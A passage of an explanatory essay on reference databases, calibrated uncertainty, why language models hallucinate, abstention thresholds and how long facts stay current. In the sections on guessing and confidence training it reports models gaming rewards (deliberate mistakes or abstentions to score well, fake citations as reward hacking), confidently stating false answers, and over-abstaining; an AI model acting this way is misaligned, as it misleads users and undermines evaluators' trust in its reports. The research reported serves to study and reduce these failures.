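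In the same test, a software bug initially made the verifier seem to raise accuracy from 84 to 99 percent. Polat and colleagues read through the 29 or so apparent errors and found that about 23 were correct values in scientific notation from which their software had dropped the power of ten. After they fixed this, overall accuracy was 95.0 percent without the verifier and 95.7 percent with it, which is no real difference.

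To allow for superseded values, they accepted a model's answer for a measured constant if it differed from the 2022 value by no more than that value's standard uncertainty or the change since the 2018 release, whichever was larger. This was fair to models that had learned the 2018 values, but the test can't show whether a model knows the current ones.

Software that checks a claim should record the conditions for each value before comparing values. For a band gap, the conditions include whether the figure was measured or calculated. For a thermodynamic constant they include the pressure and temperature, and for a population the date and the boundary of the area. If the claim doesn't include its conditions, the software can compare it with each documented version of the value, as Polat and colleagues did. But a calculated band gap would then pass even if the user had asked for a measured one.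 A system that knows what the user asked for should compare the answer only with values that meet those conditions.

### Databases that machines can query

For many years, most people read the Particle Data Group's values on web pages or in PDF files (Beringer, 2024, *New ways to access PDG data*). The group now also provides an application programming interface (API) that lets programs request values directly. Its documentation describes three ways to use the API: web requests, a Python package, and downloadable database files. Since the 2026 edition, the API has included both the Summary Tables and the individual measurements in the Particle Listings.

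The API also makes it easier to cite a value exactly. According to the Particle Data Group's *Programmatic Access to PDG Data*, the first release for the 2026 edition is version 2026.0 and the first update will be 2026.1. The group still offers the files for 2024 and 2025. A developer who records the version number can therefore show whether a value came from before or after a correction.

Google's Data Commons covers a much wider range of subjects. It combines public statistics from census bureaus, health agencies, the United Nations and other sources, and it had more than 250 billion data points by 2024. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of connecting it to Google's Gemma models. The resulting models are called DataGemma.

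In one version, the model wrote its answer as usual but added a plain-language query beside each statistic. Software sent the query to Data Commons and displayed the official figure next to the model's own. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was right about 58 percent of the time. The smaller model's own figure was right 5 percent of the time, and the larger model's 17 percent. In about 30 percent of cases, both the database figure and the model's were wrong. The database figure was usually wrong because Data Commons had no exact answer and returned a figure for a related question.

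In the other version, the system first fetched whole tables and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, along with the question. About 99 percent of the numbers in its answers matched the tables, but evaluators accepted only 72 to 76 percent of its conclusions. For example, it inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. The main weakness was coverage, because only 24 to 29 percent of the system's answers used Data Commons figures. Current models would probably write better queries and draw better conclusions than these older ones, but they still couldn't retrieve data that Data Commons doesn't hold.

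The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for a model to use outside data and software, so developers no longer need to train a special model for each database. The owner of a database runs a program called a server, which gives the model a list of tools and describes what each one does and what information it needs. Shah (2025) announced a server for Data Commons in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, and Google has hosted it for free since February 2026 (Data Commons, 2026).

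A US government pilot shows how much such a server can help. For *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues at the General Services Administration tested models in July and August 2025 on two federal datasets, one of local health statistics and one of government spending. The free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never found the right figure. When the researchers pasted the correct data into the prompt, ChatGPT read it correctly nearly every time, so the difficulty was in getting the data. They then built a server for each dataset and connected Claude Sonnet 4 to them. It correctly answered every health question and 17 of the 19 spending questions that the server was built to handle. One of the two failures happened because part of the government's own system was down.

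Many of the early errors on the health data came from confusing a release's year with the year of its data. The 2024 release contains data from 2022, but models asked about 2022 usually looked in the 2022 release. A database designer can prevent this by making the tool require the year of the data.

The pilot also included three spending questions that the server couldn't answer. The model declined to answer some of them without the server, but with it, the model sometimes tried to adapt an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer. Three questions are too few to measure how often this happens, but it is a risk because readers are more likely to believe a wrong figure that seems to come from an official source than an admission that no figure is available.

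A model may also ignore a database that could answer the question. Servers can include reference data, such as a table of identification codes, in the instructions they send to a model. *LLM within MCP Matters* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such data, in 54,000 trials with 24 models and a legal information server. Without a search tool, 23 of the 24 models used the data at least 98 percent of the time. With a search tool, nine of them used it less than 15 percent of the time. Cho and colleagues think that careful wording by each server's owner can only work around the problem. They want the applications that run the models to make the models consider a server's instructions before choosing a tool.

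Wikidata has opened a similar service. The database has about 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteers, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. Wikimedia Deutschland, which runs the project, converts the entries into vectors, lists of numbers that let software find entries with related meanings even if the words differ. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* describes tools that help a model find the right entries and then write a formal query. Many models can write queries with correct grammar but often don't know how Wikidata organises its facts. With better queries, a model could also request the start and end dates that simple queries leave out.

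### Coverage and upkeep

A verifier can check only what someone has entered in a database. The Particle Data Group can keep up because its field is small. Its 2026 edition included 903 new papers, about four per contributor. Nobody does comparable work for most of the questions people ask language models. Even Data Commons, with its billions of figures, had no relevant dataset for about a third of the queries DataGemma wrote. In 2024, its coverage was much thinner outside the United States.

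Databases also need ongoing expert work, and several lost staff or funding in 2025. For about 120 years, the Atomic Spectroscopy Group at NIST studied the light that atoms emit and absorb. It maintained the Atomic Spectra Database, which contains more than 300,000 spectral lines and receives close to a million queries a year. NIST closed the group in spring 2025, as its former head recounts in *Triumphs, Twilight and Resurgence of the NIST Atomic Spectroscopy Group* (Ralchenko, 2026). The University of Maryland and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center took on its staff within months.

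According to Physics Today's *Scientists scramble to save threatened federal research databases* (2025), the version of the database on NIST's website would stay online without updates, and the team of six expected to produce no new results during the move. They planned a copy at Goddard that would prioritize data for astronomy. Ralchenko calls the group's rate of producing evaluated data "far from satisfactory" and warns that fewer and fewer people have the expertise to do this work. New funding alone could not replace that expertise quickly.

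The cuts also affected other collections. By June 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had announced that it would retire at least 25 databases and products, including a catalogue of sediment cores from lakes and seabeds. Columbia University offered to host a copy of the catalogue but had not yet worked out how to add new entries. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025. APS News (2026) reported that the US government's physical sciences workforce shrank by 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, after shrinking by 8 percent over the previous 26 years.

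NIST's funding has held up better than its staffing so far. Congress rejected most of the deep cuts to science that the White House proposed for 2026, and Physics Today (2026) reported a slight increase for NIST. But funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million in 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). For 2027, the White House requested $729.2 million, and the House of Representatives' June 2026 draft proposed $725.4 million, a cut of 14 percent. The White House request would protect work on measurement services and artificial intelligence, but these budget lines don't show how much money goes to reference data.

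A few salaries can determine whether a database stays current, as with FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes that biologists use worldwide. In 2025 the US government ended a grant that paid five people at Cambridge to read new papers and enter the results, according to the University of Cambridge's *Drosophila Genetic Database*. FlyBase (2026) announced in March 2026 that funding had resumed for the American teams but not for Cambridge. The Cambridge team now asks laboratories for yearly contributions and warns that without them the database will be "frozen in its current state".

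A frozen database is worse for an automatic verifier than for a careful reader. If a model has learned a newer and better value, the verifier will flag it as an error and return the old one, as it did with the outdated Sackur–Tetrode reference. Developers can reduce this risk by storing with each record the date the database was frozen. The software can then report a disagreement instead of making a correction when a conflicting claim comes from a later source.

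### Language models as assistant curators

Language models could help overstretched curators by finding and extracting data from papers. *GOFlowLLM* is a system for papers about microRNAs, small molecules that can switch genes off. Curators use such papers to add entries to the Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do. Four testers found that the system cut the time per paper from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 10. Its suggested terms were right 90 percent of the time, and it identified the affected gene correctly about 75 percent of the time.

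The target gene is the most important part of such an entry, so one error in four is far too many for a reference database. The Gene Ontology accepts gene associations extracted by a language model only after a person has reviewed them. The developers published the unreviewed results on a separate website and labeled them as extracted by a language model. Curators saved time partly because they could rely on the model's written reasoning and usually didn't need to open the original article. That is efficient when the reasoning reflects the paper accurately, but a curator who reads only the reasoning may miss something the model left out.

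Models do better on simpler tasks. *Characterization and automated classification of sentences in the biomedical literature* describes models trained to find the sentences in a paper that a curator needs to read. The best models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means they found every such sentence and selected no others. A mistake can waste a curator's time or cause them to miss a sentence, but it doesn't put a false statement in the database.

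Models do less well when they have to propose what a gene does. In *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways*, curators at Reactome, a database of the chemical pathways in cells, tried a language model on 19 genes they were already working on and judged the output good or acceptable for 11. Some of the proposed interactions had no supporting paper because they came from a tool that predicts interactions.

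*Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a review of the field, describes what can happen when researchers release predictions without such checks. Researchers had used a different kind of AI model to predict the functions of 295 enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli* that they believed nobody had characterised. Experts who checked the list found that about 30 percent of the predicted functions were already in UniProt, the protein database, and that existing knowledge clearly refuted another 60 percent, so at most a tenth of the predictions could have been both new and right.

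Physical scientists have begun to use similar tools. *LitCurate* (2026) describes software that searches for papers, selects the relevant ones and extracts data in ten recorded stages. Its developers used it to build a database of how minerals deep in the Earth respond to pressure, with 1,334 entries from 205 papers. Data evaluators call this kind of database a compilation. Nobody in these studies asked a model to decide, as CODATA's evaluators do, whether an experiment has an unrecognised error or whether two results are independent.

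Using models to fill databases also makes those databases less suitable for checking models. If one model misreads a paper and its error enters a database, a verifier will approve the same misreading in another model's answer and flag the correct value. Models often make the same mistakes, so this could happen more often than by chance. A verifier could reduce this risk by using only records that a person has reviewed, if the database labels them, as UniProt does.

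## Whether stated uncertainties hold up

A stated uncertainty helps a reader only if it is about the right size. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. If evaluators attach well-calibrated standard uncertainties to a hundred independent values, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 of the true values will lie within one standard uncertainty of the recommended ones, and about 95 within two. Similarly, about 80 percent of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80 percent confidence will be right. Both tests need many cases, because a single miss proves little.

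Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence figure is useful. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and states 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a user decide which answers to check. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore measures separately how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

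### Ranges that better measurement can't narrow

Some published ranges describe real variation rather than doubt about one value. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry gives the standard atomic weight of lithium as the interval from 6.938 to 6.997. Lithium has two stable isotopes, and their proportions differ from sample to sample, so two chemists can measure different atomic weights and both be right. A better instrument would not narrow the interval, so a chemist who needs a more precise figure has to measure their own sample.

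The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, is different because every deuteron has the same mass. CODATA gives its relative atomic mass with an uncertainty of about seven parts in a trillion, and better experiments can reduce that further.

A model can confuse a range that reflects real variation with one that reflects uncertainty about a single value. Adult cats vary in weight, so a model asked how much they weigh should give a range with high confidence. A single figure with low confidence would wrongly suggest that there is one correct weight and that the model's estimate of it is unreliable.

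### The 2018 constants, four years later

Because the true value is unknown, a recommended value can reasonably be checked against a later, better one. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), using historical measurements of constants such as the speed of light. They calculated a "surprise index", the share of new results that lay more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. The index should be about 2 percent if uncertainties are well judged, but newer, more precise measurements often fell outside the error bars of the older ones.

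Experiments on human judgement have found similar overconfidence. When experts and lay people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time, the ranges typically missed it 20 to 45 percent of the time.

CODATA's evaluators publish the figures that outsiders need to test their stated uncertainties. For 44 constants, Mohr and colleagues list the change between the 2018 and 2022 releases, divided by the 2018 uncertainty. They write that most changes should ideally be smaller than 1, but only 21 of the 44 were. Eighteen exceeded 2.3, which gives a surprise index of 41 percent.

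That figure makes the evaluators look worse than they were, because 16 of the 18 large changes are the drop in the fine-structure constant, α, and the resulting shifts in 15 constants that depend on it. The table shows four of the 15.

| Constant | Proportional to | Change, in parts per billion | Change, in 2018 uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr radius (the size of a hydrogen atom) | α | −0.7 | −4.5 |
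| Electron mass | 1/α² | +1.4 | +4.5 |
| Classical electron radius | α³ | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Thomson cross-section (how strongly an electron scatters light) | α⁶ | −4.1 | −4.5 |

When α changes, a constant proportional to α⁶ has six times the relative change, but also six times the relative uncertainty. All these constants therefore missed by about the same multiple of their stated uncertainties. If α and the 15 constants that depend on it count as one case, the surprise index is 3 out of 29, or about 10 percent, which is still well above 2 percent. However, three cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

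The change in α came mainly from the Paris group's 2020 rubidium result, which replaced the faulty 2011 one. The 2011 result had only about a ninth of the caesium result's weight in the 2018 adjustment, so its error can't have moved the 2018 value much directly. It did more harm by making the caesium result look better confirmed than it was.

A large change doesn't prove that the old value was worse. If the caesium experiment turns out to be right, the 2018 value of α was closer to the truth than the 2022 value. Mohr and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing the changes by the old uncertainty alone makes them look larger. The change in α is about 3.1 when divided by the combined uncertainty of both values, instead of 4.5.

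The deuteron's relative atomic mass changed even more, by 5.0 times its old uncertainty, for an unrelated reason. The evaluators adopted new, very precise comparisons of how fast charged particles circle in a magnetic field, which depends on their mass. In the same release, the proton's mass changed by only 0.8 times its old uncertainty, and its uncertainty fell by a factor of more than six.

An error in a shared source therefore affects every value that depends on it. A physicist who treated the 16 linked values as separate evidence would count one mistake 16 times. Readers can allow for these links by looking up the correlation between any two of the constants on NIST's website. A language model's errors can be linked in the same way, but its users have no correlations to look up. If a model learned one wrong account of a company's history, it may answer twenty questions about that company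 wrongly, and a test made up of those questions would be a poor guide to the accuracy of its other answers.

### How often measurements disagree

The uncertainties that experimenters report for single measurements are less reliable than a bell curve would suggest. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician Youden explains that laboratories often estimated their errors by repeating observations under carefully controlled conditions, which reveals random scatter but not a fault that affects every reading. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

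Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested this on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by calculating

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. The table shows how often z exceeded various limits.

| Field | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
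| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Small disagreements were only somewhat more common than expected, but very large ones were tens of thousands of times more common. Medical researchers judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

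The comparisons between laboratories showed the worst agreement, even though some involved national institutes measuring important standards. In each comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Physicists and medical researchers usually have some expectation, which Bailey warns may influence what they report, so their results may agree partly because they knew what others had found. The comparisons also cover different subjects, such as toxicology, so the gap may have other causes.

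Many large errors come from causes that nobody considered. For the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron collider, near Geneva, physicists did not know that local trains affected their measurements of the Z boson's mass. With better monitoring, they then found that current leaking from the railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field.

The Particle Data Group has a more reassuring view of its own record. It publishes plots of how some of its recommended values have changed, and describes most of them as "a dull progression toward greater precision" around values consistent with the earliest ones. It also acknowledges some large jumps and warns that values sometimes move outside their quoted errors. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) praises the group for publishing the plots but disputes that the progression is dull.

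Bailey's results and the group's description can both be right. Bailey compared individual measurements and included results the group had dropped, while the plots show averages of selected data, some with enlarged uncertainties. Successive averages also share many of the same measurements, so they would tend to agree even if those measurements had a common fault. The plots cover only a few particle properties. For stable particles, which are easier to study, 9.1 percent of Bailey's pairs differed by more than two combined uncertainties, which is the best result of any category he tested but still twice what a bell curve predicts.

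*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* recommends multiplying new uncertainties by a safety factor based on past errors in the same kind of data. Bailey's results suggest a factor of about 1.9 for particle physics, where 95 percent of pairs differed by less than 3.7 combined uncertainties, compared with 1.96 for a bell curve. For the comparisons between laboratories, the factor would be about 4.6.

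A larger stated uncertainty is less likely to prove wrong but gives the reader less information. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this the dilemma of safety versus precision. A safety factor taken from the record at least gives evaluators a reason to choose one size over another.

### Why models guess

Language models often state false answers with no sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

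"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces wrong answers to two stages of development. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern. The paper shows mathematically that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

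Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even if it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between methods and models, so they may select for guessing without intending to.

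The same group's later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

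A model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for never abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment, so their analysis doesn't show how many errors better grading would prevent.

### A stated threshold and a penalty of t/(1 − t)

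Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75 percent it earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67 percent upwards. The 2026 article uses the correct figure.

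The group wants developers to add such rules to the benchmarks they already use, since a separate test of honesty can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. It also wants each question to state the rule, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

They tried this with four models that were among the best in late 2025, all of which have newer successors. They first asked the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any scoring rule. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

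| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. Stating the penalty alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the safeguard raised it to 0.30.

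All four models were overconfident on these questions. They abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, although the models were supposed to answer only when more than 75 percent confident. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90 percent were right.

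### Whether models follow the threshold

An increase in abstentions doesn't prove that a model is applying its abstention threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on an average of 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

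A model that abstains when it needs to be 50 percent sure should also abstain when it needs to be 90 percent sure. Without the added line, decisions on up to 40 percent of the questions broke this rule.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to judge their own knowledge. Each prompt included a candidate answer and its probability of being right, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer under the rule. A model following the rule would give an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right at a threshold of 50 percent, but not at 90 percent. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means using it perfectly, so poor self-knowledge was not their only problem.

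These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which at least changed their behaviour when the stakes rose. Larger models can also abstain too often. Moon cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions even though it needed to be only 10 percent sure to answer.

*I-CALM* (2026) tested a related method, stating the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model. According to Moon, the paper found that models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The two incentives can be mathematically equivalent, so a model that weighed the payoffs correctly should respond equally to both.

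*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns that if a model's confidence isn't calibrated, a high abstention rate doesn't mean that it abstains on the right questions, and Moon's results support this. Some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience and FACTS, already give credit for abstaining, but a single score can't show whether a model would adjust to a different threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary use. The harm an error does also depends on the subject. Expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than giving the wrong weight limit for a lift. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful ones, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

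### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model directly for honest percentages. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that training with rewards only for right answers often worsens calibration and increases false answers in other subjects. This is some experimental support for Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives. Their alternative asks the model for a confidence c along with each answer and adds a Brier score to the reward. The Brier score is

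(c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60 percent confidence scores 0.36. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is lowest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance. Training this way improved accuracy and calibration together.

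A poorly designed reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. If the reward is instead 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score, a model that has probability p of being right, and states that confidence, scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This is better than a deliberate mistake, which scores 0, whenever the model has any chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of gaming under some rewards, where models learned to abstain because the graders counted an abstention as a wrong answer, which the models could predict with certainty.

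### What search changes

Search often makes answers more accurate, but a model's confidence should rise only as much as its accuracy does. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was right about 70 percent of the time with its own search and 36 percent with a poor outside tool. If it had stated 70 percent confidence whenever it had search results, it would have been well calibrated with its own search but overconfident by 34 points with the poor tool. A calibration figure measured with one search tool may not hold for another.

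Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a model graded only on right or wrong answers can still earn a point by guessing, but not by saying it found no answer. Search also does little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### A record of past errors

Readers can judge how much to trust a particular uncertainty by checking how far the constant moved between releases of CODATA's tables, or by looking at the Particle Data Group's plots, which cover decades. For example, the fine-structure constant recently moved by 4.5 times its stated uncertainty, while the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's hardly moved. Users of a language model usually have no comparable record for the subject they ask about. An overall benchmark score doesn't help much, because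 a model may be reliable on capital cities but not on drug doses.

Developers or outside testers could keep such a record. For each test question, they would store the model's version, the subject, the answer, the stated confidence, the date, and whether the answer was right. Software could then apply the equivalent of a safety factor based on past errors. For example, if a model gave 400 answers about drug doses with 90 percent confidence and 312 were right, the software could show users 78 percent instead of 90.

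The number of questions determines how precise the entry is. The standard uncertainty of a measured rate p from n independent questions is

√[p(1 − p)/n],

which is about 2 percentage points for 78 percent of 400. With only 25 questions it would be about 8 points, too much to show that the model was overconfident. Linked errors also matter here. If the 400 questions came in groups of ten, each group about one drug, and the errors within a group had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth only about 143 independent questions. The uncertainty would then be about 3.5 points.

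A record for one subject may not apply to another. Moon applied the threshold outside the model, comparing it with a corrected estimate of each answer's chance of being right. This worked fairly well when the correction came from the same questions. But a correction based on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, did worse on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75 percent, it did worse than telling the model that it could abstain. Testers would therefore need separate entries for well-known and obscure facts within a subject.

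They would also need questions the model should decline to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a test of questions about invented things, events after the model's cutoff, obscure facts, and documents the model hasn't received. A record without such questions would make a model that never declines look better than it is.

Keeping the record up to date would be harder for models than for constants. Decades of past errors can inform the next estimate of a constant, but developers replace their models within months, and a new version may have different weaknesses. Testers would have to repeat the questions for each version and add enough new ones to detect whether the model had learned the old answers. But they could check stated uncertainties in days rather than the decades physicists need, because testers already know the answers and don't have to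 wait for a better experiment.

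## How long a changing fact can be relied on

Even a well-calibrated uncertainty applies only to the date the value was recorded. Suppose a census finds that a town had 9,850 people on 1 April 2020, with a standard uncertainty of 50. The ±50 allows for residents the census missed or counted twice, but not for births, deaths and moves since then. Someone who wants today's population therefore has to ask both whether the figure was right in 2020 and whether it still holds.

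Widening the ± is a poor way to express doubt about whether a figure is still current. If a town is growing, its old population figure is too low and gets worse every year, but a ± implies that the error could equally go either way. A name can't have a ±. A language model's confidence is also easy to misread. If a model gives 95 percent confidence in a chief executive's name, that may reflect only how clearly the training text identified that person, without accounting for the chance that someone else has since taken the job.

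### Expiry dates and reference dates

A certified reference material is a sample with a carefully measured property, which laboratories use to check their instruments. Two international standards, ISO 17034 and ISO 33401, require its documents to state a period of validity. Choquette (2025), in *NIST Policy with respect to SRM/RMs currently in use without a statement*, explains that NIST prints an expiry date only if the material might become unstable enough to matter. Otherwise the certificate is valid indefinitely, as long as the user stores the material as instructed and NIST hasn't declared it expired. NIST does this when it can no longer support the certified values, so a certificate may lapse even if the sample is unchanged.

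Many producers use a retest date instead of an expiry date. In *Expirations / Retest Dates*, Cerilliant, a maker of chemical reference standards, quotes US drug regulators as saying that nobody should use a material after its expiry date, while a retest date only means that someone should examine it again. Producers should base both dates on stability studies. Cerilliant says that when a retest date arrives, it measures the material's purity again, and the concentration if it is a solution. If the material passes, the company issues an updated certificate with a new date. A stored fact could also have a retest date, after which a system would check the fact before using it again.

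Radioactive standards weaken predictably, so their certificates give the activity, the number of nuclei that decay each second, at a stated moment. A certificate that NIST (2017) issued for nickel-63 gives a reference time of noon on a particular day. In its table of recent standards, NIST lists the reference date and the uncertainty in separate columns. To find the activity after a time t, the user calculates

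A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where A₀ is the certified activity and h is the half-life. For cobalt-60, h is 5.27 years, so a source of 100 kBq (100,000 decays per second) falls to 100 × 2^(−3/5.27), or about 67 kBq, after three years. If the certificate's uncertainty was 1 percent, the new value is still good to about 1 percent. A user who overlooked the reference date would be almost 50 percent too high.

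These dates are reliable because physicists know the law of radioactive decay and producers have tested how stable their materials are. No such law determines how long a chief executive stays in the job, but we can calculate an average tenure from past records.

### The chance that a fact still holds

The simplest model assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment. Let T be the mean time that a fact of some kind lasts. Divide the elapsed time t into n short periods, each with a chance t/(nT) of a change. The fact survives all of them with probability [1 − t/(nT)]ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

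exp(−t/T).

Suppose chief executives in an industry stay four years on average, and 18 months have passed since the model's effective cutoff for the subject. The chance that the same person is still in charge is exp(−1.5/4), or 0.69. If the model's confidence in the name was 95 percent at the cutoff, and well calibrated, the chance that its answer is right today is 0.95 × 0.69, or about 0.65. This calculation assumes the two uncertainties are independent and ignores the small chance that a wrong name has since become right.

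The formula also gives a retest date. If the chance of being right starts at c and should not fall below p, the fact needs checking after

t = T × ln(c/p).

With c at 0.95, a system that answers only at 75 percent confidence or higher could rely on the chief executive's name for about 11 months. With a 90 percent threshold, it would need to check the name after less than three months.

Cobalt-60 decays according to the same equation, but a 100 kBq source contains about 24 trillion atoms, so the fraction that decays in three years is almost perfectly predictable. A single fact is more like one atom because it has either changed or it hasn't. The 0.69 describes the average outcome for many similar facts.

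T is also uncertain. Five changes of chief executive in 20 years suggest a T of four years, but a random count of five has a standard uncertainty of √5, or about 2.2. The chance that the chief executive is unchanged after 18 months could then reasonably be from 0.58 to 0.81. Pooling many companies gives a larger count but may mix stable facts with unstable ones. If half the jobs last one year on average and half last seven, the overall mean is still four years, but the chance of no change after 18 months is only about 0.52.

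### Where a constant rate fails

A known end date is far more useful than an average, because the formula gives the same answer whether someone has just taken office or is about to leave. Tom Wolf governed Pennsylvania from January 2015 to January 2023, serving the two consecutive terms that the state allows. With a T of eight years, the formula gives an 83 percent chance that any record of the governor still holds after 18 months. The real chance was zero for a record from December 2022 and close to 100 percent for one from February 2015, since only death, resignation or removal could have ended that term early.

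An election has a known date but an uncertain result. The chance that the old answer holds stays near 100 percent until the handover, then drops to the incumbent's chance of re-election. A more general formula allows for this:

exp[−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du],

where h(u) is the rate of change at time u. A constant rate means that h is always 1/T. For a governor, h is close to zero except for a spike on inauguration day.

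A merger or scandal can make a fact outdated without warning, and may change several at once. A takeover can replace a company's owner, chief executive and headquarters in the same week, so a system that assumed these facts change independently would underestimate the chance that all of them are outdated. How often a fact changes may also depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the Games but doesn't change between them.

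### Asking a model how soon an answer will change

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026), the source of the medal table example, tested whether models can estimate these rates. It sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from within an hour to never. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight Meta model, classified each question 13 times, and its most common choice became the label. For 1,121 of the questions, the class depends on circumstances, as it does for the medal table.

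Six other open models then classified the questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best, choosing the right class 52 percent of the time when the prompt included a few examples. It came within one class 79 percent of the time, but even an error of one class can matter. If "a year" means a T of one year and "a few years" means a T of four, the chance that a fact still holds after 18 months is 0.22 for "a year" and 0.69 for "a few years".

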